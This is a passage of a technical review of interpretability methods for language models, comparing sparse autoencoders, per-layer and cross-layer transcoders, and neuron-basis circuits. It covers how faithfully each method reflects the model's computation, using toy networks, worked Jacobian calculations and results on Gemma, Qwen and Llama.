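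A single head of this kind can't distinguish between some character counts. In the circle example, two and eight remaining characters both give a score of 0.995, because they are equally far from five. A second head whose score peaks at ten gives 0.96 and 0.998, which separates them. The model uses sets of about three heads with different offsets. One of these heads could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17 on its own, but the set's summed outputs could. Later layers store the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, where a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't. That boundary predicted line breaks on real text with an area under the ROC curve of 0.91.

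Many heads together produce the curve. The five most important heads in the first layer predict the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and adding heads from the second layer raises it to 0.97. Each head effectively counts the tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens.

The researchers used this account to predict what text would confuse the model. Some of the counting heads attend to "@@" in records of code changes, where it can mark the start of a line's content. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt drew their attention away from the line breaks and disrupted the model's prediction. Of 180 two-character strings tried in the same places, most had moderate effects and a few, mainly related to code, had large ones. Strings that drew more of the heads' attention away from the line breaks also tended to disrupt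 the prediction more. This supports the account more strongly than intervening on a latent would, because the researchers changed only the text.

### What a list of latents leaves out

The same mechanism can also be described in terms of latents. If ten latents represent the count and ten the width, a head has 100 weights between them, and three heads have 300. Apart from reconstruction error, these weights contain the whole comparison. But a list of them doesn't show that the ten latents are points on one curve, or that each head rotates the curve by a different amount. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra effort of understanding the separate pieces a "complexity tax". The angles between the dictionary's decoder directions contain the geometry, but finding it takes further analysis.

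The researchers probably would not have found the curve without the latents. Their first attempt used only patching and probes, which are simple models trained to read a chosen quantity from activations. It made little progress because they did not know that the model represents line width and character count separately, or that it stores the width at line breaks. Query–key attribution then helped them find the comparison between the two. The top key was a latent for previous lines of 40 to 60 characters, and the top query was a latent for a current count of 35 to 50. The geometric method also needs a quantity that researchers can measure and vary, such as character count. To study the meaning of the planned word, they relied on latents alone.

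Curved representations could also distort the dictionary. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling as dozens of latents divided the circle into ever smaller arcs. An SAE might therefore use many latents on a common curve, leaving fewer for rarer features. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, however, the SAEs stopped subdividing early, and Michaud and colleagues leave open which case real models resemble. The line-break study is mildly reassuring because only ten latents in a dictionary of 10 million cover the character count, and similar ones appear in dictionaries of other sizes.

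## Whether a transcoder computes as the model does

Ten latents that mark points on a curve make the line-break mechanism harder to understand, but they don't misdescribe it. Olah treats this as a problem of simplicity. He is more concerned about mechanistic faithfulness, the degree to which a replacement uses the same internal steps as the model. A dictionary that lacks it gives a wrong account of the computation, even if that account is easy to read.

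Unlike an SAE, a transcoder replaces a computation, so it can match every output on its training text while computing those outputs differently, as the one-latent transcoder did for network B. Ameisen and colleagues add that even a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with no error on its training text could have learned a different function, and would then fail on unfamiliar text.

Two things limit how far a transcoder's computation can diverge from the model's. Training on broad text makes two different functions less likely to agree by accident. A transcoder also has to reproduce the model's state after every layer, using only one nonlinearity. Olah compares this to sorting algorithms. Many of them produce the same sorted list, but two that had to match each other's memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm. The comparison suits per-layer transcoders better than CLTs, whose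 latents can write to layers far beyond the one they read from.

Nobody knows the true algorithm of a large model, so researchers have to test a transcoder's faithfulness indirectly, as Ameisen and colleagues did with their interventions. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* separates reconstruction (how well a transcoder approximates the MLP's output) from replacement (how well the altered model stands in for the original). A good replacement should respond to changes as the original does. In small networks with hand-picked weights, researchers know the mechanism and can compare a transcoder with it directly.

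### A transcoder that memorises one input

Olah's example is a layer that takes the absolute value of each coordinate, which two ReLU neurons per coordinate can do exactly:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

In the training data, each coordinate is zero with some probability and otherwise random between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these inputs learns almost exactly the neurons in the formula.

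Olah then made 5% of the training data copies of a single point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, \dots, 0)$. The transcoder now learned an extra latent of the form

$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(s\, p \cdot x - b)$$

where $s$ and $b$ are learned numbers. With $s = 2$ and $b = 5$, for instance, the latent has the value $2 \times 3 - 5 = 1$ at $p$ and outputs $(1, 1, 1, 0, \dots)$, which is correct. At $(1, 1, 0, \dots)$ it is off. Olah calls this a datapoint feature. The original layer treats $p$ like any other input, so the latent records something that only the transcoder memorised.

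The sparsity penalty explains why the transcoder does this. At $p$, the faithful solution needs three active latents, one for each nonzero coordinate, while the memorising solution needs one. Olah used the tanh penalty, which adds roughly $\lambda$ to the loss for each strongly active latent, so memorising lowers the loss by about $2\lambda$ whenever $p$ occurs. If $p$ makes up a fraction $r$ of the data, the average reduction is $2\lambda r$, so memorising has no advantage without both repetition and a sparsity penalty. This fits Olah's finding, from varying both $\lambda$ and $r$, that their product determines whether datapoint features form.

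This benefit requires the three ordinary latents to be off at $p$, and Olah observed that their directions had rotated to achieve this. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ could become $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_3)$. The new latent is zero at $p$ and still correct when only $x_1$ is nonzero. But if $x_2 = -0.6$ and everything else is zero, it outputs 0.3 in the first coordinate, where the answer should be 0. Memorising helps overall only if the benefit at $p$ outweighs errors like this one. When it does, it also introduces errors into latents that would otherwise have been right.

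To measure memorisation, Olah takes each latent's output at $p$ and subtracts the largest of its first three coordinates from its length along $p$, counting negative results as zero. An output of $(1, 1, 1)$ has length $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ along $p$ and a largest coordinate of 1, so it scores 0.73. An output of $(1, 0, 0)$ has length 0.58 along $p$, which is less than its largest coordinate, so it scores zero. The transcoder's total is the sum of these scores over all latents. Olah describes this measure as crude.

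Ordinary text contains many repeated passages, such as software licences, and a language model may well have memorised them too. If it has, a datapoint feature is the right description. Finding one in a transcoder for a real model therefore doesn't show whether the transcoder computes as the model does until someone checks whether the model has memorised the same passage.

### Matching derivatives as well as outputs

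At $p$, the memorising latent gives the right output for the wrong reason. The Jacobian, the layer's matrix of derivatives, shows the difference. For the first three coordinates, the original layer and the latent with $s = 2$ have

$$J_{MLP} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{TC} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the original, each output depends on its own input. In the transcoder, each output depends equally on all three.

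Olah argues that the Jacobian is a natural way to compare mechanisms in a single layer. Comparing weights works poorly because reordering the neurons, or doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights, changes the weights but not the computation. Neither change affects the Jacobian of a ReLU layer. This Jacobian is the sum, over active neurons, of each neuron's output weights times its input weights, so it also reflects which neurons are active together. Derivatives also distinguish networks A and B. Both output 1 at $(1, 1)$, but a small increase in $x_1$ raises only A's output.

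Jacobian matching adds the squared difference between the two matrices to the transcoder's loss:

$$\| J_{MLP} - J_{TC} \|_F^2$$

The subscript $F$ means that the squares of all the entries are added up. In the example, the three diagonal entries differ by 1 and the other six by 2, so the penalty is $3 \times 1 + 6 \times 4 = 27$.

Computing full Jacobians for every token would be far too expensive. In GPT-2 small, each would have 768 × 768 entries, about 590,000. Olah instead multiplies both matrices by a random vector $v$, using

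$$\| J_{MLP} - J_{TC} \|_F^2 = K\, \mathbb{E}_v\, \| J_{MLP}\, v - J_{TC}\, v \|^2$$

where $K$ is a constant that depends on how $v$ is drawn. If the entries of $v$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the cross terms average to zero and $K$ is 1. Suppose each of the three entries is 1 or −1 at random. Two of the eight possible vectors have equal signs, and each gives 75. The other six give 11 each. The average is $(150 + 66)/8 = 27$, as it should be. Backpropagation computes products of this kind cheaply without ever constructing the matrices.

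With this term in the loss, the datapoint feature disappeared from Olah's transcoder. The latents for the three coordinates remained slightly rotated, so the recovered mechanism was close to the true one but not exact.

A transcoder might also learn to satisfy the penalty without becoming more faithful. A latent with large weights and a very negative bias can be barely active, adding little to the output or to an L1 penalty, yet still have a large effect on the derivatives. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(10x - 9.99)$ is only 0.01 at $x = 1$, but its slope there is 10. Researchers who defend image classifiers against adversarial attacks call a similar trick gradient masking. The tanh penalty discourages this more than L1 does, because it penalises barely active latents more heavily. Olah suggests also penalising the size of each latent's contribution to the Jacobian, which depends only on the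 latent's weights and whether it is active.

A transcoder should not match the Jacobian perfectly if the model uses superposition. Suppose a feature is spread over ten neurons that also help represent other features. When the feature is present, all ten neurons are active, and the Jacobian includes the effects of their other roles too. Olah expects one large singular value for the feature and nine small ones for the neurons' other roles (singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of a set of perpendicular directions). A transcoder that reproduced the small ones would be copying interference. But in a real model, nobody can tell in advance which part of the Jacobian is useful and which is interference, so it is unclear how close a match to aim for.

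Olah tested Jacobian matching only on this toy example and asks readers to treat the note like early results shared at a lab meeting. Sawant and Krejčí still list the method as a proposed solution in their 2026 review. There is some reason to want it in practice, because Lindsey and colleagues found that larger transcoders seemed to match the MLP's Jacobian less well in an 18-layer language model.

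### A cross-layer transcoder that skips a step

The absolute-value transcoder imitates one layer, so it can misrepresent only what happens inside that layer. A CLT can also misrepresent how many steps a computation takes. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) show this with a network that they wired by hand to compute

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

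Each input is 1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The network has two MLP layers and no attention. The first layer has four neurons, which detect the four ways in which one of the pairs can differ:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

The second layer has one neuron, which checks that both pairs differ:

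$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

| $(a, b, c, d)$ | Active in the first layer | $i$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | $e = 1$, $g = 1$ | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1, 1) | $e = 1$ | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | none | 0 |

All nine quantities, from $a$ to $i$, have their own directions in the residual stream, so superposition plays no part.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed both layers perfectly using eight latents in the first layer and none in the second. Four of the eight each activated on one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote the intermediate values and the final answer directly. The other four activated in cases where one XOR is false and set the corresponding intermediate values to zero.

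A graph drawn from this CLT links the inputs to the answer but doesn't link the intermediate values to it. In the real network, the answer depends entirely on those values. The researchers confirmed that cutting the connection between the two layers breaks the computation. Per-layer transcoders also reconstructed every case, but they kept both steps. Their second-layer latents read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and were active only when the expression was true. A per-layer transcoder for the first layer can't write the second layer's output, so it can't take the shortcut from inputs to answer.

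A simplified version of the lookup table shows what the shortcut can get wrong. The term $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$ equals 1 at $(a, b, c, d) = (1, -1, 1, -1)$ and 0 on the other 15 training inputs. Adding three similar terms for the other true combinations reproduces $i$ on every training input. But at $(2, -1, 1, 1)$, the original network has $e = 2$ and so $i = 1$, even though $c$ and $d$ are equal, while the lookup table gives 0. The table's logic is arguably better here, but it fails to predict the network's output.

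### Why skipping a step costs so little

On an input that makes the expression true, the original network activates two neurons in the first layer and one in the second, while the shortcut activates a single latent. A sparsity penalty can favor the shortcut even though a shallow network often needs many more units than a deep one to compute the same function. The penalty applies only to active units, and each unit of a large lookup table is rarely active.

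The remaining cost is that of the extra decoder vectors, which let the latent write to later layers. The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use takes the norm of all of a latent's decoder vectors joined end to end. If a latent writes to nine layers with vectors of length 1, this norm is

$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2 + \cdots + 1^2} = \sqrt{9} = 3$$

Adding the vectors' separate lengths would give 9. Joining them makes the length for writing to nine layers only three times the length for writing to one. The tanh function then reduces the difference in penalty further. If the latent's activation times the constant $c$ is 1, the penalty in units of $\lambda$ is $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$ for writing to one layer and $\tanh(3) \approx 0.995$ for writing to nine. Activating a second latent in a later layer would instead bring the total penalty to about 1.52.

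The loss rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents and does not depend on the number of computational steps. Lange and colleagues call the result depth collapse, in which latents in early layers do computations that the model does in later layers. A TopK rule that only counts active latents does not penalize decoder vectors.

### Signs of skipping in language models

If depth collapse happens in real models, CLTs should have more active latents in early layers than per-layer transcoders do. Lange and colleagues trained both kinds on GPT-2 small, using 100 million tokens and about 10,000 latents per layer, and aimed for an average of 12 to 15 active latents in each layer. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as its later ones, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers at every depth. Both were trained on a loss summed over all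 the layers, so neither the summed loss nor the model's activations can explain the difference.

The pattern is weaker in a larger model. Zhuo and colleagues, who cite the finding, saw some of it in their CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base. This CLT pools its active latents across layers. Layer 3 received 13.8 of them on average, more than expected from its low reconstruction error, but layer 16 still received the most. Across layers 5 to 27, the number of latents a layer received correlated at 0.85 with how hard that layer was to reconstruct. In their JumpReLU version, the number of active latents varied far more, from 1.35 to 28.49 per layer, and was also highest at layer 16.

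Vision transformers also seem to differ from GPT-2. Chatzoudis (2026) measured how much each layer's latents contribute to the reconstruction of each later layer, and found that nearby layers contributed most on every dataset and model tested. Depth collapse therefore varies in strength, and the reasons are unknown. Differences in the model, the sparsity rule and the dictionary size could all contribute.

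Lange and colleagues looked at attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B on several dozen prompts, including memorised passages, sentences written for the purpose and internet text. They added up the positive contributions to the most likely next token, layer by layer. With per-layer transcoders, the total grew roughly linearly with depth, whereas with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), nearly all of it came from latents in layers 0 and 1.

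This comparison is less decisive than the one in GPT-2. Different groups trained the two sets of dictionaries, so they may differ in more than architecture. The measure also attributes all of a latent's output to the layer where the latent reads its input. If the model computes a feature at layer 1 and then strengthens it at layers 2 to 20, the measure attributes the whole contribution to layer 1, even if the CLT represents this correctly. The curves show that early latents dominate the CLT's graphs, but not how much of this comes from the CLT skipping steps in the model's computation.

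### Two accounts of the MIT licence

The researchers' most detailed case is a sentence from the MIT licence, a widely used software licence. After the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B continues with "sell". The sentence surely appeared many times in its training data, so the question is whether the model only retrieves the word from memory or also uses its general knowledge of English.

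In the graph from per-layer transcoders, two groups of late latents are active on "or". One promotes every form of the word "sell", including "sold", "selling" and "sale". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. Together they give "sell" a probability of nearly 100%. The verb latents receive input from the earlier verbs in the list. The "sell" latents depend on the model recognising "and/or" and a software licence, and they also receive some direct input from words typical of this licence. On this account, the model uses its ordinary grammar to predict the next word, and memory corrects the prediction.

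The CLT's graph also has latents that promote "sell" and one that is active at exactly the commas in this list. But these latents connect mainly to latents in layers 0 and 1 that identify individual tokens or are active on most text. The researchers found no counterpart to the verb latents there. According to this graph, the model looks up a memorised passage and uses little grammar.

The two accounts imply different results for a licence the model has never seen, so the team wrote one with a similar list of verbs. The verb latents were active there too, and steering them away from their normal values changed the predicted verbs to forms such as "publishing" and "licensing". On the original licence, the same change made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell". In a separate test, the latents were active at the expected place in 11 of 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs,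 and in none of 20 control prompts.

These experiments are good evidence that the model has a direction that affects verb forms in more than one kind of text, and that the CLT's graph leaves it out. They don't show that depth collapse caused the omission. The CLT could have missed the feature because it has a limited number of latents or was poorly trained. In response to such doubts, Lange and colleagues point out that the loss consistently favors CLTs that omit features in the middle layers. They plan further case studies to see whether the pattern recurs.

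The researchers also concede that no one knows how Gemma actually produces the licence text. It may retrieve the passage with a shallow lookup, in which case the CLT would be right and the per-layer transcoders would have added steps that the model doesn't take. The steering results make it hard to dismiss the verb latents entirely, but steering along a direction can change a prediction even if that direction contributes little when the model runs normally. For language models, the researchers claim only preliminary evidence.

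### When a shorter path is a fair summary

A shorter path isn't an error if the layers it merges only strengthen one feature. Representing that feature once also avoids a long chain of latents, where the trace breaks off if a dictionary lacks one of them.

The line is hard to draw, as the Copenhagen prompt shows. The chain of Copenhagen latents in the per-layer graph looks like repetition, but these latents also activate a latent for Denmark, and the two groups then strengthen each other from layer to layer. The CLT's graph lacks this exchange. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT is unfaithful here if the original model contains it.

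Lange and colleagues propose a way to tell whether two layers are strengthening the same feature or computing something in two steps. If both layers write in the same direction, they are probably strengthening the same feature. If the earlier layer writes in a nearly perpendicular direction, which the later layer reads and turns into something else, the model has taken two steps. Blocking only the information that passes from the earlier layer to the later one can confirm this. Repeated strengthening should largely survive the block, but a two-step computation should fail, as it did in the XOR network.

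Some critics ask why the number of steps should matter if the replacement is always right, since a network with one hidden layer can compute the XOR expression correctly. Lange answers that such a cross-layer transcoder could reconstruct everything and still be unfaithful, because it is meant to teach people how the original model solves the task, and that model uses two steps.

The critics reply that an unfaithful circuit does harm only when it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. Lange regards faithfulness as a stronger requirement. Two models might both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would always match, but an explanation of how one multiplies would be false of the other.

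The disagreement narrows if predictions about interventions also count. If someone paused the repeated addition halfway and added 1 to the running total, the final answer would rise by 1. The school method may have no such total to change. Someone who mistook one method for the other would therefore predict the result of this experiment incorrectly, even though they predicted every ordinary answer correctly. This matters more for editing a model or monitoring an intermediate result than for only forecasting its outputs.

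### Tests and remedies

If a CLT has more active latents in its early layers than per-layer transcoders for the same model, this suggests that those latents have taken over work the model does in later layers. A stronger sign is a layer where the CLT has no active latents but the model's neurons are clearly doing something. Researchers can also draw a graph from each kind of transcoder for the same prompt and investigate where the two disagree, but only interventions on the original model can establish which graph is right.

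Another check would be to test the replacement on unusual inputs. This is simple for the XOR network, where any input other than 1 and −1 would do, and Lange thinks it might be feasible for language models. CLTs did badly on memorised passages, which ought to be the easiest case for a lookup table. This may be a clue to whether they compute as the model does, but Lange has no explanation for it.

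Researchers have proposed several changes to training or architecture, but have tried few of them.

| Change | Result or main concern |
|---|---|
| Match the MLP's Jacobian | Removed the memorising latent in Olah's toy |
| Use sparse mixtures of linear transforms | Closer to the MLP's Jacobian than transcoders in an 18-layer model, but harder to label |
| Add up each latent's decoder norms separately | Little effect in an informal trial on Qwen3 |
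| Penalise uneven numbers of active latents across layers | Untested; may force latents into layers that do little |
| Let latents write only to the next few layers | Untested; steps within that range could still disappear |
| Reward latents whose activity follows that of real neurons | Untested |

Lange and colleagues thought the most promising of their suggestions was to use separate decoder norms, which would raise the sparsity penalty for writing to nine layers from 3 to 9. A researcher who tried this while training cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3 saw little change in how the active latents were distributed over the layers. The decoder norms also varied more, which made the constant inside the tanh harder to set.

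The tanh may be part of the reason for this disappointing result. For a strongly active latent, where the activation times $c$ is 1, raising the norm from 3 to 9 adds almost nothing to the penalty, because $\tanh(3)$ is already 0.995. The same change matters more for a weak activation. If the activation times $c$ is 0.1, the penalty rises from $\tanh(0.3) \approx 0.29$ to $\tanh(0.9) \approx 0.72$. Penalizing the decoder norms separately, outside the tanh, would avoid this problem, and the same researcher suggested trying it.

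Limiting how many layers a latent can write to reduces the number of decoder matrices a CLT needs. A CLT for an 80-layer model needs 3,240, one for each pair of layers that a latent can connect, including each layer paired with itself. If each latent could write to only five layers, about 400 would be enough. Latents could also no longer bypass most intermediate steps by jumping from the first layer to the last. But a feature that the model does maintain throughout would need a new latent every five layers, so graphs would regain some of the length that CLTs removed.

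## Neurons and known circuits as a check on transcoders

Researchers turned to dictionaries because neurons were hard to interpret. But neurons are part of the model, so a circuit built from them uses the model's own weights and needs no error nodes for its MLPs. Training a transcoder is worthwhile only if it explains something that the neurons don't.

In 2025 transcoders seemed clearly better than neurons. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two, keeping only the neurons whose activation passed a threshold. For a given number of active units, the transcoders reconstructed the MLP's output more accurately and disturbed the model's predictions less. However, this comparison did not include the simpler test of running the circuit-tracing algorithm on the neurons themselves.

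### Circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues traced circuits through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. They reused the subject–verb agreement test of Marks and colleagues, but built the circuits from the activations inside the MLP, before its output matrix, instead of the arbitrary coordinates of the MLP's output vector. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

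SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller until the team stopped estimating effects with integrated gradients, which took ten backward passes and gave noisy results, and switched to relevance patching (RelP), which takes one. RelP runs the model normally, but when computing gradients it holds the attention weights and rescaling factors fixed and treats each nonlinearity as multiplication by a constant. Where two quantities are multiplied, it also halves the gradient. For a product $gu$, multiplying each factor by its gradient gives $gu$ twice, so halving makes the two contributions add up to $gu$.

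With RelP, about 200 neurons almost completely reproduced the model's preference for the correct verb, and removing them destroyed that preference. SAE circuits of similar size did about as well, although those circuits could also include error nodes. The SAEs came from Llama Scope, and the experiment did not include transcoders.

Arora and colleagues also asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with large effects, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". The groups match those Anthropic researchers had found in a different model using a cross-layer transcoder. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state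 instead of its capital.

These circuits are sparse but not yet easy to read. The account of the Dallas question covers fewer than a tenth of the neurons found, and people chose those few because their descriptions made sense. On the agreement task, explaining just over 80% of the behaviour took about 100,000 edges between neurons.

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, treated the MLP's thresholded neurons as a ready-made dictionary and found that it can match learned dictionaries on standard benchmarks. This result may reflect weaknesses in the benchmarks as much as the interpretability of neurons, since partly random dictionaries score nearly as well as fully trained ones.

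### Two units from one neuron

Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski made the most direct comparison between neurons and transcoders in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. The Gemma, Qwen and Llama models they studied have gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of the stream:

$$a = \sigma(g)\,u, \qquad g = w_{gate} \cdot x, \qquad u = w_{up} \cdot x$$

The function $\sigma$ is close to zero for negative inputs and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. When the neuron is strongly active, therefore,

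$$a \approx g\,u = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(g+u)^2 - (g-u)^2\right]$$

If $g$ and $u$ are both 3, $a$ is about 9 and comes entirely from the first square. If $g$ is 3 and $u$ is −3, $a$ is about −9 and comes entirely from the second. The neuron adds its output vector to the stream when the input lies along $w_{gate} + w_{up}$, and subtracts it when the input lies along $w_{gate} - w_{up}$. These two situations can have unrelated meanings, so Shabalin and Piotrowski count each neuron as two units. An MLP in Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 units. Keeping only the 64 or so most active units on each token turns the MLP into something like a narrow TopK transcoder.

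Neurons have a reputation for mixed meanings partly because of their weaker activations. In one test, a language model was given ten passages for each of two units and had to decide which unit a new passage belonged to. It did about as well with neurons as with transcoder latents when the passages came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse with neurons when they came from the whole range.

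### Latents that copy neurons

Neuron graphs and transcoder graphs often contained nodes that activated on the same passages, promoted the same tokens and had similar connections, so Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the weights. They count a latent as matched to a neuron if its encoder row and decoder column both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with that neuron's input and output directions, respectively. This standard is demanding because two random directions in the 2,560 dimensions of Gemma 3 4B typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

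The table gives some of their results at a threshold of 0.7. "Early" and "late" refer to the first and second halves of the model. The last two columns count a latent once for every token on which it is active.

| Model | Matched share of dictionary, late (%) | Matched share of activations, early (%) | Matched share of activations, late (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.2 | 22 | 53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7 | 22 | 55 |
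| Qwen3 14B | 9.4 | 46 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1 | 24 | 34 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3.8 | 26 | 14 |

Matched latents account for more than half of late activations in 7 of the 13 open transcoders examined, two of which are cross-layer. They are a small part of most dictionaries but on average are active more than ten times as often as other latents. They also make up at least 40% of attribution graph nodes in the last third of the layers for every transcoder tested except one, where they make up about 38%.

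A matched latent isn't always an exact copy of its neuron. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the median matched latent is active about a third as often as its neuron. The latent may be easier to interpret because it leaves out many of the weaker activations, where neurons' meanings tend to be mixed.

### Agreement with the MLP's derivatives

Olah proposed matching Jacobians as a way to train more faithful transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski use them to test transcoders that already exist. On a given token, each active latent contributes its decoder column times its encoder row, so the transcoder's Jacobian is

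$$J_{TC} = \sum_{i \text{ active}} d_i\, e_i^{\top}$$

They measure agreement by flattening $J_{TC}$ and the MLP's Jacobian into vectors and taking their cosine similarity. A sum over a few dozen latents can't match the full Jacobian of an MLP with thousands of neurons, so even the best transcoder would score below 1.

At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder scores about 0.3. Its matched latents score the same on their own, while its unmatched latents score about 0.05. In the later layers of six Gemma 3 transcoders, an equal number of the MLP's most active neurons scores 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder.

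A small calculation suggests that the test doesn't favour single neurons, even though the MLP's Jacobian is a sum over neurons. Suppose a latent is spread evenly over ten active neurons, each with a slope of 1, whose weight vectors are perpendicular and have length one. Its similarity to each neuron is $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$, too low for a match. But its overlap with the MLP's Jacobian is $10 \times 0.32 \times 0.32 \approx 1$, the same as for a latent that copies one neuron. Accurate latents that combine several neurons should therefore score well, but most of the unmatched latents apparently don't.

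This is stronger evidence than a good label or a low reconstruction error, but it applies only to very small changes to the input. An unmatched latent could still help predict what happens when a larger change switches neurons on or off, and nobody has tested this.

In a preliminary analysis of two open cross-layer transcoders, latents that wrote more to later layers tended to resemble neurons in their own layer less, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful, as Lange and colleagues had suspected. However, latents that correctly merge features strengthened by several layers might show the same pattern, because each one represents many neurons.

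### Latents that recur across training runs

If a latent corresponds to something in the model, a second training run with different starting weights should produce it again. SAEs often fail this test. Delisle and Tan cite an earlier result that only 30% of latents recurred for Llama 3 8B. In five of the models they studied, the latents with the largest effects on predictions were the least stable. On average, 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no counterpart in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 chosen at random.

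Much of this comes from the single direction that holds most of the variance in these models. A TopK rule limits how many latents are active but not how strongly they activate, so several latents at an angle to the direction can reconstruct it as well as one latent along it. Each run learns a different set. Delisle and Tan removed the direction from the SAE's input and added it back to the output. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Across whole dictionaries, only 44–68% of latents recurred after this correction.

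Shabalin and Piotrowski ran the same kind of test on TopK transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. A latent counts as recurring if its encoder and decoder both have a similarity above 0.7 with those of some latent in the other run.

| Latents in dictionary | Recurring | Matched to a neuron | Both | Recurring share of activations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 29.6 |
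| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 20.4 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 13.7 |

The largest dictionary has about 30 times as many latents as the smallest, but only a little over twice as many that recur. Its 22,000 recurring latents are close in number to the MLP's 20,480 units. However, the share of recurring latents that match a neuron falls as the dictionary grows, from 78% in the smallest to 48% in the largest, so the stable part of a transcoder is not just the list of neurons.

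JumpReLU transcoders fit that conclusion even less well. Of 262,000 latents, about 67,000 recur and only 13,000 match a neuron, so at least 54,000 are stable without being copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for these latents, which are probably the best candidates for something real that individual neurons don't show.

Unfinished training may also explain some of the instability. In a TopK transcoder, the median unmatched latent's encoder still had a similarity of 0.48 with its random starting direction, while matched latents had almost no similarity with theirs. Two runs that start from different random directions and move only part of the way will end in different places. In the JumpReLU transcoder, however, most latents still in use had moved far from their starting directions.

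Initialization can also make latents resemble neurons. When the encoder rows were initialized at neuron directions, the share of latents whose encoders had a similarity above 0.5 with a neuron rose from 11% to 92%. Training reached the same loss, but faster. The loss evidently leaves many encoder directions almost undetermined, so the number of latents that resemble neurons depends partly on initialization.

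### Predicting well without reconstructing well

Keeping only the most active neurons and changing nothing else works badly, as Ameisen and colleagues had found. In Gemma 3 4B the fraction of variance unexplained is above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average output. Shabalin and Piotrowski then multiplied each layer's pruned output $y$ by a single trained matrix:

$$\hat{y} = W y + b$$

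With this correction, the model's predictions were closer to the original than with transcoders, as measured by KL divergence, across the models they tested. Reconstruction error, however, remained substantially higher. They infer that transcoders use some of their capacity to reproduce details of the MLP's output that hardly affect the model's predictions.

That may be right, but the comparison favours the neurons. The team trained the matrix partly to reduce the KL divergence, whereas transcoders normally learn only to reconstruct. Training on predictions had also lowered the KL divergence of skip transcoders in GPT-2, so a fairer test would give transcoders the same correction and training.

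### Addition in Llama

A circuit that researchers already understand in terms of neurons provides a more concrete test. Earlier research traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons at layer 18, which write into a 16-dimensional space. Setting these neurons to zero lowers the model's accuracy on addition from about 94% to 23.6%. In the widest Llama Scope dictionary, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder latents that write into the same space. Removing these latents' contribution to the MLP's output lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

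Of the 87 latents, 63 have decoders that closely match one of the 28 neurons and tend to be active on the same pairs of numbers as their neurons. The other 24 match poorly, and 14 of them are never active on the addition problems.

| Latents removed | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3 |
| 63 well-matched latents | 75.2 |
| All 87 | 30.6 |

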